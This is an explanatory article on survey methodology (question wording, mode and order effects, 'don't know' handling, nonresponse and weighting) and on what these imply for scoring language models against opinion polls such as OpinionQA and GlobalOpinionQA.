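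Shuffling the answer options spreads the order effect evenly across them rather than removing it, so the published percentage is an average over several orders. A model given the options in one fixed order is therefore tested slightly differently from the people it is compared with. Researchers can easily fix this by averaging the model's answers over the same orders.

Studies have repeatedly found that more people say yes to each item when they have to answer yes or no to every one than when they can tick all that apply from a list (Pew Research Center, 2019). A yes-or-no question makes them consider an item they could otherwise skip. Pew concluded that separate questions tend to be more accurate and now avoids tick-all lists in its online surveys where it can. Older data may still contain such lists, and a low percentage from one can mean either that few people would say yes or that few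 people read that far.

### What came before the question

Earlier questions in a survey can also change how people answer later ones. Pew Research Center has measured both contrast effects, which make the answers to two questions more different, and assimilation effects, which make them more similar.

In October 2003, 45% of people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage favoured legal agreements that would give gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples, compared with 37% of those who had not. After rejecting marriage, some people may have seen legal agreements as a reasonable compromise. The order of the questions did not significantly affect answers about marriage.

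An assimilation effect appeared in November 2008, just after Barack Obama's election. Pew asked whether Republican leaders should work with Obama or stand up to him, and whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans or stand up to them. When the question about Democratic leaders came first, 82% wanted them to cooperate, and 81% wanted Republican leaders to do the same. In the reverse order, the figures were 66% for Republican leaders and 71% for Democratic leaders. The second result was close to the first in both orders. People who had said that one side should cooperate seem to have felt that they should hold the other side to the same standard.

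No fixed correction will remove these effects, because their size changes with events. In December 2008, 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance as president. Pew had found a similar effect in December 2004, when asking about Bush first raised the figure from 51% to 57%. A correction based on the 2004 results would have removed only six of the ten points in 2008.

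### Talking to an interviewer

The same question can produce different answers on the telephone and online, which researchers call a mode effect. To measure it, Pew Research Center randomly assigned members of its American Trends Panel who normally answered online to a telephone interview or a web questionnaire. About 1,500 people completed each version in the summer of 2014. Pew weighted each group separately to match the American public and compared answers to 60 questions. The table shows some of the larger differences reported in *From Telephone to the Web* (2015).

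| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with own family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with own social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton (all respondents) | 19% | 27% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton (Republicans and leaners) | 36% | 53% |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination (white respondents) | 50% | 37% |
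| Black people face a lot of discrimination (Black respondents) | 71% | 86% |

Most of the largest differences fit social desirability bias. It is harder to tell a stranger that you are unhappy at home, or that you can't stand a politician the stranger may like, than to click the same answer when you are alone.

The last two rows are the most important for comparing models with groups. Black and white respondents were 21 points apart on whether Black people face a lot of discrimination when surveyed by telephone, but 49 points apart online. Perhaps both groups softened their answers when they had to speak to someone. A study would find moderate disagreement or a deep division depending on which results it used, and a model that matched the size of one gap would miss the other.

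For some questions, we have reason to trust one mode more. The Living Library's *Personal finance questions elicit slightly different answers in phone surveys than online* reports another randomized test by Pew, in which 15% of telephone respondents and 26% of web respondents said a family member had helped them financially in the past year. People have more reason to hide such help than to invent it, so the web figure is probably closer to the truth. It is much less clear which figure for family satisfaction is right. Describing their family life favorably to an interviewer may even make people feel more satisfied with it for a moment.

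Social desirability doesn't affect answers to every personal question. In the 2014 experiment, survey mode made no significant difference to how happy people said they were, whether they said they had done volunteer work or how important they said religion was in their lives. Mode also had little effect on approval of Donald Trump in the later test.

The surveys in OpinionQA all took place online, but Pew's surveys of other countries use a mix of modes. A difference between two countries in GlobalOpinionQA could therefore come partly from a difference in survey mode.

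### How far answers usually move

These examples make survey answers look easier to change than they usually are. Pew's guide is meant to teach people how to write questions, so it uses cases where the answers changed strikingly. To find the typical effect, researchers need to choose a broad set of questions before they know the results. The 60-question experiment did something close to this, but it tested survey mode, not wording.

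Pew Research Center found an average difference of 5.5 percentage points between survey modes and a median of 5. Eight of the 60 questions differed by at least 10 points. Four didn't differ at all, and another 24 differed by less than 5 points, mostly within the range of chance. The average probably overstates the mode effect somewhat, because for each question Pew used either a commonly reported answer or the one that differed most, whichever gave the larger figure, and because two groups of 1,500 people would differ by about 1.5 points on an evenly divided question through chance alone. But the respondents were used to surveys and the questions had been tested on the telephone for years, which Pew thinks may have kept some effects small.

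An error of five points changes the score by at most 0.05 on a question with two answers, which is enough to matter for close comparisons, though larger gaps are safer. According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI's ada model scored 0.811 against very conservative Americans and 0.791 against very liberal ones, a difference of 0.02. Errors on different questions will partly cancel in an average, so the ranking may well be right, but a gap that small should be checked against other wordings before anyone relies on it.

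Pollsters also answer the criticism that wording drives their results by pointing out that experts test questions before using them, as Pew does. Testing catches confusing questions and those that ask two things at once, but it can't settle which of two clear wordings is neutral. People answered differently when asked about "the means to end their lives" and "committing suicide" because they understood both phrases.

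The other reply is that a flawed question can still measure change if the wording stays the same. Pew Research Center kept some old questions for this reason, although it would write them differently today. Suppose the wording adds b points to true support, which goes from t₁ to t₂. Then

(t₂ + b) − (t₁ + b) = t₂ − t₁

and the bias disappears. In Pew Research Center's 1999 typology survey, 57% said that the government should do more for needy Americans even if it meant going deeper into debt. The figure had stayed between 46% and 50% in six surveys from 1994 to 1996. "Even if it means going deeper into debt" may well have lowered support every time, but this would not create an 11-point rise between October 1996 and 1999. The argument does need b to stay the same, and the questions about George W. Bush show that it sometimes doesn't.

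This argument defends polls well but gives only weak support for using them as targets for language models. The constant error b cancels out when a pollster reports that support has risen by 11 points, but it remains in the 57% level of support against which a researcher scores a model.

### Whether models react to wording as people do

If question wording shifts people's answers in predictable ways, a model that simulates a public should show the same shifts. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this on nine models, most from Meta's Llama 2 family and two of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Starting from questions in OpinionQA, they wrote 739 pairs to test five known effects: acquiescence, the use of "forbid" rather than "allow", the order of the answers, the presence of a middle answer, and the addition of "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle answer. They made another 1,839 pairs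 by adding typing errors or scrambling letters inside words. Earlier research suggests people can still read text with these changes. They drew 50 answers from each model for each version of a question.

A human-like model would shift its answers in the known direction when a question is changed in a way that affects people, and would keep the same answers when the change is harmless, such as a typing error or scrambled letters. No model did this for all five effects, and the harmless changes significantly altered every model's answers. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training came closest to the human pattern, but harmless changes still altered its answers for three of the five sets of questions.

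Tuning on human ratings, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, seemed to make matters worse. The Llama 2 chat models reacted less than the versions without this tuning to most changes of wording, but more to the typing errors and scrambled letters. When typing errors or scrambled letters significantly affected both versions of a model, the chat version shifted more in 21 of 27 comparisons.

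Tjuatja and colleagues also calculated each model's OpinionQA score and found that it was a poor guide to how the model reacted to changes in the questions. The two GPT-3.5 models had almost identical scores but responded to the changes very differently. A model can therefore come close to the human percentages for the printed version of a question but go wrong when a pollster rewrites it. This is a problem for social scientists who want to test draft questions on a model before paying for interviews, because they need the model to predict the effect of rewriting.

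There is less evidence about how people respond than there seems to be, because Tjuatja and colleagues didn't give their question pairs to people. They took the expected direction from earlier studies of other questions, and some of their changes go well beyond the ones those studies tested. In the example they print for "forbid" and "allow", one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Nobody knows how people's answers to the two versions would differ.

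There also seems to be a problem with the paper's formula for the effect of answer order. It takes the number of times models chose the fourth option in the reversed list and subtracts the number of times they chose the first option in the original list. When a question has four options, these are the same answer, at the bottom of one list and the top of the other. A preference for the top of the list would therefore give a negative result, but the paper treats a positive result as human-like. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who relies on the answer-order findings should check the code.

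The models tested are also old now, and they don't include GPT-4, which gave too few valid answers. Wu and Xiao found in 2026 that the order of questions changed a newer system's predictions, which suggests that some kind of sensitivity remains, but they didn't compare it with a split ballot on people. A better test would give the same two versions to random halves of a human sample and to current models, then compare the size of the shifts as well as their direction. Pollsters would have to write new pairs of questions for it, because the results for the classic pairs are probably in the models' training data.

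## "Don't know" answers and skipped questions

In most surveys, some participants skip a question, refuse to answer it or say they don't know. Survey researchers call all of this item nonresponse. Researchers who compare language models with the public mostly leave these people out of the results for that question and treat the remaining answers as the public's opinion. How much this distorts the measure of public opinion depends on why people didn't answer and whether the pollster offered an option such as "don't know".

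### What a missing answer can mean

The obvious reason for saying "don't know" is not knowing enough about the subject. *Scale sensitive response behavior*, an article in Survey Practice, lists five more reasons, which the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar summarized in 1997. People may be torn between two sides and find no middle answer, or have a neutral view and find no neutral answer. They may not understand the question, or may be unsure what the points on the scale mean. They may also be satisficing, which means settling for any acceptable answer to save effort. Others withhold their answer because it is private or embarrassing.

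Survey files often don't distinguish between people who skip a question or answer "don't know" because they are in a hurry, because they are torn, or because they have never thought about the subject. It makes sense to estimate the opinion of a person in a hurry, and a torn person's view belongs somewhere in the middle. But someone who has never thought about the subject has no opinion to estimate, so any answer a researcher fills in is made up. Some people with no view also choose "neither agree nor disagree", probably because it is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance. OpinionQA counts these people as moderates when it places their answer at the centre of the scale.

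People who choose not to answer a question may hold different views from those who answer it. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, cite the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that a "don't know" option lets people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration. If opponents of integration say "don't know", the remaining answers make the public look more tolerant than it is. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky argued that dropping non-answers excludes the views of some groups more than others. People with little money or education were more likely to say "don't know" about welfare spending, although many of them had the most to gain from it, so polls understated support for it.

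### Experiments on offering "don't know"

A pollster can offer "don't know" as one of the answers, accept it only from people who volunteer it, or leave it out and let people skip the question. In 1974, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested what difference this makes by asking half of a national sample whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. They asked the other half the same question but added the option of not having enough information to say. The share who gave no opinion was 7% without that option and 29% with it.

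The balance of opinion hardly changed, however. Among people who gave an opinion, 84% of the first group and 85% of the second said that the courts were not harsh enough. A repeat in 1982 gave a similar result, although "don't know" rose only from 4% to 14%. Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who give an opinion unless they are offered "don't know" as an answer. The experiment shows that about a fifth of the public were floaters on this question in 1974, but not whether they had real opinions about the courts.

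George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati therefore asked about something nobody could already have an opinion on. In a study published in 1980, they asked local residents whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which didn't exist, should be repealed. About a third took a side when the interviewer didn't offer "don't know" as an option, and far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. This shows that some people will give an answer with no earlier opinion behind it, known as a non-attitude. It doesn't show how many do so on real issues, which people have at least had a chance to hear about.

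Krosnick and colleagues came to the opposite practical conclusion in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002). They used nine experiments from three household surveys, conducted face-to-face and by telephone around 1990. People with the least education were the most drawn to "no opinion", which the researchers took as a sign of satisficing. They also checked whether people gave the same answers when asked again later, and whether the answers responded to a change in the question. Leaving out the option made neither measure worse, though it should have if many of the extra answers were random guesses. They concluded that offering the option can discard real opinions. Many polling organizations now leave it out.

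The two findings are compatible. Answers about the invented law show that people can respond without having an opinion, but Krosnick and colleagues found that such responses didn't noticeably damage the data as a whole on ordinary questions. Their evidence on education is ambiguous, though, because people with less schooling may also know less about policy. Stable answers are not conclusive either, since someone who has never heard of a law but distrusts the government may give the same answer every time.

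Elkjær and Wlezien repeated the test online, which is closer to how Pew now surveys Americans. They recruited 4,810 people from Prolific, a panel of volunteers, and randomly assigned them to answer eight policy questions with or without a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, but people who weren't offered "don't know" skipped only 10 of 19,240 (0.05%). Among those who were offered it, 15% of answers were "don't know" or a skip. The figure was 38.5% for the estate tax (a tax on what people leave when they die), 20% for capital gains tax and about 6% to 13% for the other issues.

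Letting respondents skip a question is therefore no substitute for a "don't know" option. A low rate of missing answers in an online survey may only mean that the pollster gave people no easy way to say they had no opinion. One respondent told Elkjær and Wlezien that they had answered "don't know" on the estate tax, then were asked the same question a few pages later without that option. The respondent called the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

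For the public as a whole, leaving out "don't know" still had little effect on the balance between support and opposition. Among people who took a side, the average shift was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The largest, on Covid vaccine mandates, was three points. But leaving out the option can change which answer is most common, even when the balance is stable. On the estate tax, a majority favored abolition when "don't know" was left out, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered.

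The effects were larger among the 18% of respondents who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics. When "don't know" was available, their support rose by 5.6 points for an infrastructure bill and by 7.2 points for *Roe v. Wade*, the court decision that had legalized abortion nationwide. Their support for keeping the estate tax fell from 49% to 39%. The best-informed respondents barely changed their answers on these questions. On infrastructure and abortion, the option reversed which of the two groups was more supportive. On three of the eight issues, though, the poorly informed didn't move in the direction Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted.

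The prediction was that people without an opinion choose at random, which pulls a group's result towards 50–50. If a share g of the group guesses and the others support a policy at a rate t, the survey records support of

(1 − g) × t + g × 0.5

To move support for the estate tax from 39% to 49%, g would have to be 0.91. It seems unlikely that nine in ten of the poorly informed answered at random. Some of them may have followed a hunch, such as a general dislike of taxes, and some of the ten-point shift may be due to chance, since the group was small.

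Omitting a "don't know" option matters for research that compares models with demographic groups, because political knowledge tends to vary with income and education. Without that option, a survey could create or hide a difference of opinion between rich and poor, and a model would score lower for not reproducing the error.

### What the datasets do with non-answers

Santurkar and colleagues left "Refused" out of OpinionQA's distributions because the Wasserstein distance requires answers that can be placed on a scale, and a refusal can't be. They compared refusal rates separately, averaged over all questions. The average rate was 1.5% for people, and for models it ranged from 1.75% (OpenAI's text-davinci-001) to 21.2% (AI21's j1-grande).

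The high rates probably don't show reluctance. If a question has four answers plus "Refused" and a model gives every letter equal probability, "Refused" gets 20%. The models with rates between 13% and 21% included the four trained only to predict text, which may have been dividing probability among the letters in this way. The dataset lists "Refused" as an answer, but online surveys usually let people skip a question instead of showing them that option. If Pew's surveys did the same, the models were given an option that people never saw. A user of the dataset should check the original questionnaires before comparing the models' rates with the human rate of 1.5%.

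A score based on the probability of each answer letter can also miss a refusal entirely. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues and read their written answers. They counted a refusal if the model picked "Refused" or declined to answer in its own words. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%, and stricter instructions about the format generally led to fewer refusals. For the smallest model, the written answer differed from the most likely letter in up to 66% of cases. Santurkar and colleagues had tested other models, so the higher refusal rates can't all come from the change of method. All of these models are now old, but a score based on letters could still miss a new model's refusals.

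GlobalOpinionQA has no single rule for "Don't know" answers. "Don't know" is a lettered option in two of the examples that Durmus and colleagues print, on male executives and on jobs for immigrants, but it is missing from another, on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. They calculate a country's percentages from the people who answered the question, so "Don't know" seems to count as an answer on some questions and to be left out of others. The Jensen-Shannon distance can handle it as an answer because the measure ignores the order of the options.

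The wording of the question about sex offers three answers: acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. The model's list has a fourth, "Depends on the situation", to which the model gave a probability of 67.3%. Interviewers probably recorded this answer when people volunteered it but never read it out. People might have chosen it more often if interviewers had offered it. The same may be true of "Don't know" in the other two examples, since the wording of those questions doesn't mention it either.

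Studies of simulated samples also tend to drop non-answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had models play 5,441 imaginary Americans and compared their answers with those of the same number of real people in the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey. For each of ten questions, they calculated percentages after removing people who gave no substantive answer. These people made up between 0.3% and 13.7% of the human sample, depending on the question, so the target percentages for each question describe a slightly different set of people.

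Chapala and colleagues studied whether models lean towards socially approved answers on subjects such as race and refugees. Berinsky would expect people with socially disapproved views on these subjects to say "don't know". If they did, the remaining human answers also lean towards approved answers, and the comparison understates how far the models are from the public.

### One poll and several targets

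Suppose 40% of a sample favor a policy, 30% oppose it and 30% say "don't know". A researcher comparing a model with this poll has to decide how to handle the "don't know" answers. The table shows the result of each of five options.

| Treatment of the "don't know" group | Favor | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it and rescale the rest | 57% | 43% | – |
| Assume it leans two to one against | 50% | 50% | – |
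| Keep it as an answer | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Assume everyone in it is in favor | 70% | 30% | – |
| Assume everyone in it is opposed | 40% | 60% | – |

Let F be the share of the sample in favor and D the share who say "don't know". If everyone who says "don't know" has a hidden opinion, true support lies between F and F + D, here between 40% and 70%. We can't narrow this range from the poll alone. Rescaling gives F / (1 − D), which is right only if the people who said "don't know" would have split the same way as everyone else. Schuman and Presser's results on the courts fit this assumption reasonably well, but Berinsky studies cases where it fails.

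With two answers, the OpinionQA score is 1 minus the difference between the model's and the public's share in favor of the policy. A model that favors it 57% of the time gets a perfect score against the rescaled target. It would score 0.93 if the undecided lean two to one against the policy, and 0.83 if they all oppose it. The score also doesn't account for how often the model declines to answer, so a model could refuse 99% of the time, split its remaining answers 57 to 43, and still score 1 against the rescaled target.

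The range from F to F + D is as wide as the share of missing answers, which averages only 1.5% in OpinionQA. But if a survey gets a low rate by offering no "don't know" option, some people who are unsure will pick one of the listed answers, and the results can't show how many did. In Elkjær and Wlezien's sample, the estate tax question had almost no missing answers in one half and 38.5% in the other, although the two groups knew equally little about the tax.

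### Filling in the missing opinions

A researcher can estimate people's missing answers from the survey's other data about them instead of dropping those people. Statisticians call this imputation. The usual method, multiple imputation, fills the gaps several times with different plausible values. The more the results vary between the completed datasets, the larger the final margin of error.

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models fill in missing survey answers better than statistical programs. For each opinion question, they took 500 people who had answered it, deleted half of the answers and had the models or programs restore them. They used six models whose weights anyone can download and data from four surveys, including the Pew data in OpinionQA, and produced more than 5 million imputed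 answers. They deleted answers at random in some tests and according to people's political ideology in others. In the hardest tests, the chance of deletion depended on the missing answer itself, as it would if people with unpopular views kept quiet.

They then used the completed data to estimate how strongly each opinion is related to political ideology. A good method should give nearly the same result as the full data, and its 95% confidence intervals should contain that result about 95% of the time. When answers were deleted at random, the intervals from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained it 76% of the time if the prompt included only the person's traits, and 91% if it also included the answers of 100 similar people. Predictive mean matching, a standard statistical method, reached 96%. Its typical error was about the same as that of the model with examples. When deletion depended on the answer,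 the intervals from both contained the full-data result about 88% of the time. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, so Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the statistical methods.

Dropping the incomplete cases also reached 89% in the hardest tests, but this doesn't make it safe for estimating public opinion. When people with one opinion are missing from the data, the estimated relationship with ideology can still be accurate, but the estimated share who hold that opinion will be wrong.

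They also found that common measures of accuracy are a poor guide to imputation. One reason is that accuracy is highest when a model always gives the most likely answer. Suppose that 60% of some group favor a policy and the model can't predict which ones. If it always fills in "favor", it is right 60% of the time but makes a divided group look unanimous. If it fills in "favor" at random for 60% of people, it gets the percentages right but is right about individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

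Holtdirk and colleagues ranked 84 ways of prompting one of Alibaba's Qwen models, first by accuracy and then by how well the imputed data preserved the relationship with ideology. The two rankings correlated at 0.32 at most, although rankings from two halves of the same test correlated at 0.58 to 0.69. When the deletion of an answer depended on what the answer was, the correlation between accuracy and preservation was near zero or negative. Accuracy was a useful guide for a smaller Qwen model, so the problem depends on the model.

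Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions match. It did better but also failed in the hardest tests. Like the measures that OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use, it ignores who gives which answer when applied to a whole population, so a model could swap the answers of liberals and conservatives without lowering its score.

The experiment deleted answers that people had given, so it shows nothing about people who say "don't know" because they have no opinion. There may be no right answer to restore for them.

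### Whether models should say "I don't know" as often as people

A model that simulates a survey should reproduce its missing answers, because a researcher testing a questionnaire needs to know which questions people won't be able to answer. How often the model says "don't know" should also depend on the question's format. A good simulation of Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents would say "don't know" to the estate tax question nearly 40% of the time when that option is offered and almost never when it isn't.

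Scoring a model against a survey requires comparing, for each question, how often people and models answer and how their answers are distributed. OpinionQA's average refusal rates don't fully cover the first comparison, because a model could match the public's 1.5% average while refusing questions that people readily answer.

Some evidence suggests that models and people avoid the same subjects. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) set aside eight European Social Survey questions that at least one of their ten models would not answer. Four of these were also the questions that people had left unanswered most often. But the models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.8% to 20.8% on the same questionnaire, so developers' choices matter too.

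How often a model declines to answer also depends on the test. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports on 11,528 calls to eight models and concludes that a model's refusal rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the pattern of non-answers depended more on the study being replicated than on the model family. A model adjusted to match the public's refusal rate on one survey therefore should not be expected to match it on others.

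The case for matching is much weaker in conversation. When people say they don't know whether to keep the estate tax, many mean that they know little about it. A chatbot can explain how the tax works and give the main arguments on each side, and claiming ignorance to four users in ten would help nobody. If a user asks what Americans think of the tax, the chatbot should report the share who said "don't know" along with the other answers. Leaving it out would suggest that everyone had chosen a side, when nearly four in ten of the people who were offered "don't know" had not.

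## Who answers polls, and how far weighting corrects for those who do not

A split-ballot experiment compares two random halves of one sample, so its result can hold even if the sample is unlike the public. A model's target is the reported shares themselves, and these are wrong when the people who take the survey differ from those who don't, however carefully the pollster wrote the question. In American polling, most people selected for a survey now don't take it at all, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse.

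### From a letter to an answer

Pew recruits for the American Trends Panel by mailing a letter with a small payment to random addresses from the Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey, then invites that person to join the panel. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average. Pew pays them $5 to $20 for each, paying more to groups that seldom respond.

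About 7% of American adults didn't use the internet in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?*, and they differ a good deal from those who did. Pew has tried to include them by using paper questionnaires until 2016, tablets with a data plan until early 2024, and telephone interviews since then.

Most people drop out of this process somewhere. Imagine that Pew selects 1,000 adults. At the rates in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) for Wave 198, 120 of them would complete the first survey, 89 would agree to join, 36 would still be active members in August 2026, and 33 would answer. As a product,

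0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.92 ≈ 0.033

which is the cumulative response rate of 3%. Not all the losses are refusals, though. Pew Research Center also retires some members from groups that the panel has too many of, such as the highly educated, and stops inviting those who skip its yearly profile survey.

Pew recruits new panel members every year to replace those it loses. In May 2026 it invited all 11,190 active members to take Wave 193, and 10,091 did, according to Pew's statement for that wave. OpinionQA draws on an older version of the panel. Pew recruited by calling random telephone numbers until 2018, so everyone in the dataset's earliest waves, from 2017, had answered the phone and then agreed to join.

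Survey panel members who have filled in dozens of questionnaires may no longer be typical of the public, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. They may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or register to vote after several questions about voting. They could also slowly acquire more opinions than other people have, since a question about the estate tax, for example, gives them a reason to work out a view on it. This change is subtler but could matter more for comparisons with models.

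Pew reports that most studies, including one of its own, found that panel conditioning, in which taking repeated surveys changes how people answer, has no serious effect on the quality of its data. Pew interviews only part of its panel in many waves, which may reduce conditioning, and compares new members with long-standing ones. The comparison is useful but can't isolate conditioning completely, because people who stay for years may have been different from the start.

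### How weighting works

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Of these, 600 are graduates, 70% of whom say yes, and 400 are not, 40% of whom say yes. The unweighted share is (420 + 160) / 1,000, or 58%. If graduates make up only 35% of the population, each graduate should count for 35/60, or about 0.58 of a person, and each non-graduate for 65/40, or about 1.63. The weighted share is then

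0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 40% = 50.5%

and a clear majority has turned into an even split. GlobalOpinionQA's unweighted formula would give 58%.

Real samples are unbalanced on many traits, and correcting one disturbs another. Suppose that 100 of the graduates and 100 of the non-graduates are under 35, an age group that makes up 30% of the population. After the correction for education, they make up 22% of the weighted sample. Scaling them up to 30%, and everyone else down to 70%, lowers the graduates' share from 35% to 34.1%. The pollster therefore corrects education again, then age again, until both match the population, a procedure called raking. Raking matches the totals for each trait but not necessarily for combinations of traits, such as young graduates, so Pew also matches the totals for several combinations.

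Pew's weighting has several steps:

1. Each member starts with a base weight that reflects the chance of recruitment. A person with half the usual chance counts double.
2. Pew adjusts the weights of the whole panel to match known population figures, to make up for people who refused or dropped out.
3. If a wave goes to only part of the panel, Pew corrects for unequal chances of selection. Wave 198, for example, invited every Asian American member.
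4. Pew adjusts the weights again among those who answered.
5. It trims the most extreme weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that no single respondent counts for too much.

Most of the population figures come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and cover age, gender, education, race and region. Pew also weights on volunteering, internet use, religion, party affiliation, and turnout and vote in the 2024 election. The figures for religion and party come from another Pew survey, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey. If too few Republicans answer that survey, and its own weights don't fix this, the error will carry over into the panel.

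Weighting costs precision, because a sample in which some people count for much more than others behaves like a smaller one. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over all respondents' weights. In the example it comes to 1,000² / 1,260, or about 793, so the correction for education costs the pollster about a fifth of the interviews.

Pew's published margins of error allow a rough estimate of its effective sample sizes. A simple random sample of 10,091 would have a margin of 1.0 points, but Pew gives 1.4 for Wave 193, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 4,900. Wave 198 had about half as many respondents, and its margin of 1.6 corresponds to an effective sample of about 3,750. Wave 193 therefore had about twice as many respondents but an effective sample only about 30% larger. One likely reason is that when Pew invites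 only part of its panel, it can choose members so that the respondents already resemble the public and need less weighting.

### When non-respondents think differently

In the example, 50.5% is right only if the graduates who answered resemble all graduates, and the non-graduates who answered resemble all non-graduates. Weighting always needs an assumption of this kind. It can correct for having too few non-graduates in the sample, but not for differences between the non-graduates who answered and those who did not.

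In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026), Peter Enns and Joey Marshall argue that pollsters can no longer assume that people who don't answer surveys are similar to those who do. That was plausible in the 1990s, when 36% of people answered telephone surveys. Enns and Marshall report that the most rigorous American surveys now get response rates between 1.6% and 3.4%. Both work for Verasight, a firm that conducts probability and opt-in surveys, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but they give evidence for it from outside Verasight.

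Enns and Marshall also warn that weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose that 60% of graduates are interested in politics, and that the graduates who answer are typical. Only 40% of non-graduates are interested, but the figure is 70% among those who answer, because a political survey puts the others off. If graduates make up 35% of the population, the true overall figure is 47%. A survey of 600 graduates and 400 non-graduates gives 64% unweighted. Weighting by education raises this to 66.5%, because it gives more influence to the non-graduates, whose respondents are atypical. Enns and Marshall write as if this would happen whenever the less educated people who answer are more interested than others with their level of education. But weighting raises the estimate only if they are also more interested than the graduates who answer. If they are less interested than those graduates, weighting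 moves the estimate down towards the true figure, though perhaps not far enough.

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error in a survey's average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the answers (0.5 for an evenly divided yes-or-no question), and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking the survey and saying yes. With 10,000 respondents from 260 million adults, the square root is about 161. If ρ is 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 161 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points.

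In this case, even a correlation as small as 0.0005 means that people who would say yes are about 17% more likely to end up in the survey than people who would say no. A difference of that size between people who trust institutions and people who don't is plausible. The error of 4 points is typical of a simple random sample of about 150 people. The effective sample size calculated from the weights would not reflect this error, because it measures only the precision lost to uneven weighting.

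Interviewing more people through the same process doesn't solve the problem. With 40,000 respondents and the same 17% difference, the survey would still be 4 points off, but its margin of error would be half as wide. Bradley and colleagues applied Meng's formula to surveys of Covid vaccination in 2021. A survey of Facebook users with about a quarter of a million responses a week overstated the share of vaccinated adults by well over ten points, while a panel with about 1,000 responses a week came much closer to the official count.

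Nobody can calculate ρ for an opinion, because that requires knowing the true answer. But the formula still helps us judge how small a difference in willingness to respond could explain a gap between a model and a survey.

### Checks against known facts

For some questions, government records or large official surveys approximate the truth well. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from panels recruited at random by address, including Pew's own, and three were opt-in samples. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with official figures on 28 subjects, such as work, health and family. The table gives the average errors reported in Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

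| Group | Address-recruited panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (28 subjects) | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Ages 18–29 (25 subjects) | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Hispanic adults (25 subjects) | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

The three panels performed about equally well, with average errors between 2.3 and 3.0 points. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that they were accurate on marital status, home ownership, smoking and how people had voted in 2020. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and Social Security by 15.

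All three panels, however, overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of actual turnout, and the third was 3 points too high. Pew concludes that people who join address-recruited panels are unusually active citizens, as it had found in its own panel in 2016. A year earlier, it had described weighting for political engagement as controversial because there were no generally accepted figures to weight to.

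If a sample has 8.5 points too many voters, and voters and non-voters differ by 20 points on some issue, the result will be off by about 1.7 points (0.085 × 20), which is tolerable for most purposes. The gap, and therefore the error, could be much larger on questions about interest in politics, trust in government or the value of voting. The 2026 weights include turnout, based partly on voter records. Pew's older description of the panel mentions registration and volunteering but not turnout, so OpinionQA's targets probably give politically active people too much influence.

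Enns and Marshall object that the benchmark study can't settle whether probability samples are generally better. Two of the opt-in samples came from marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers, and all three used simple quotas, which fall short of the best current practice. Pew says that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme might have changed the samples' relative accuracy. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because three cheap opt-in samples don't represent all opt-in samples, and *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* is of little use to a buyer judging a firm with better methods. The results for the address-recruited panels are more directly useful here, because OpinionQA's data come from one such panel.

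Probability samples do less well when tested against elections. Enns and Marshall cite an analysis, which Enns co-wrote, of 355 polls from the two months before the 2020 presidential election. All 81 polls with probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. If the errors were due only to chance, some of these polls would have underestimated it. In 2024 the probability polls were on average 0.9 points more accurate than the others, but among pollsters who met certain standards of openness about their data, they were about a point less accurate.

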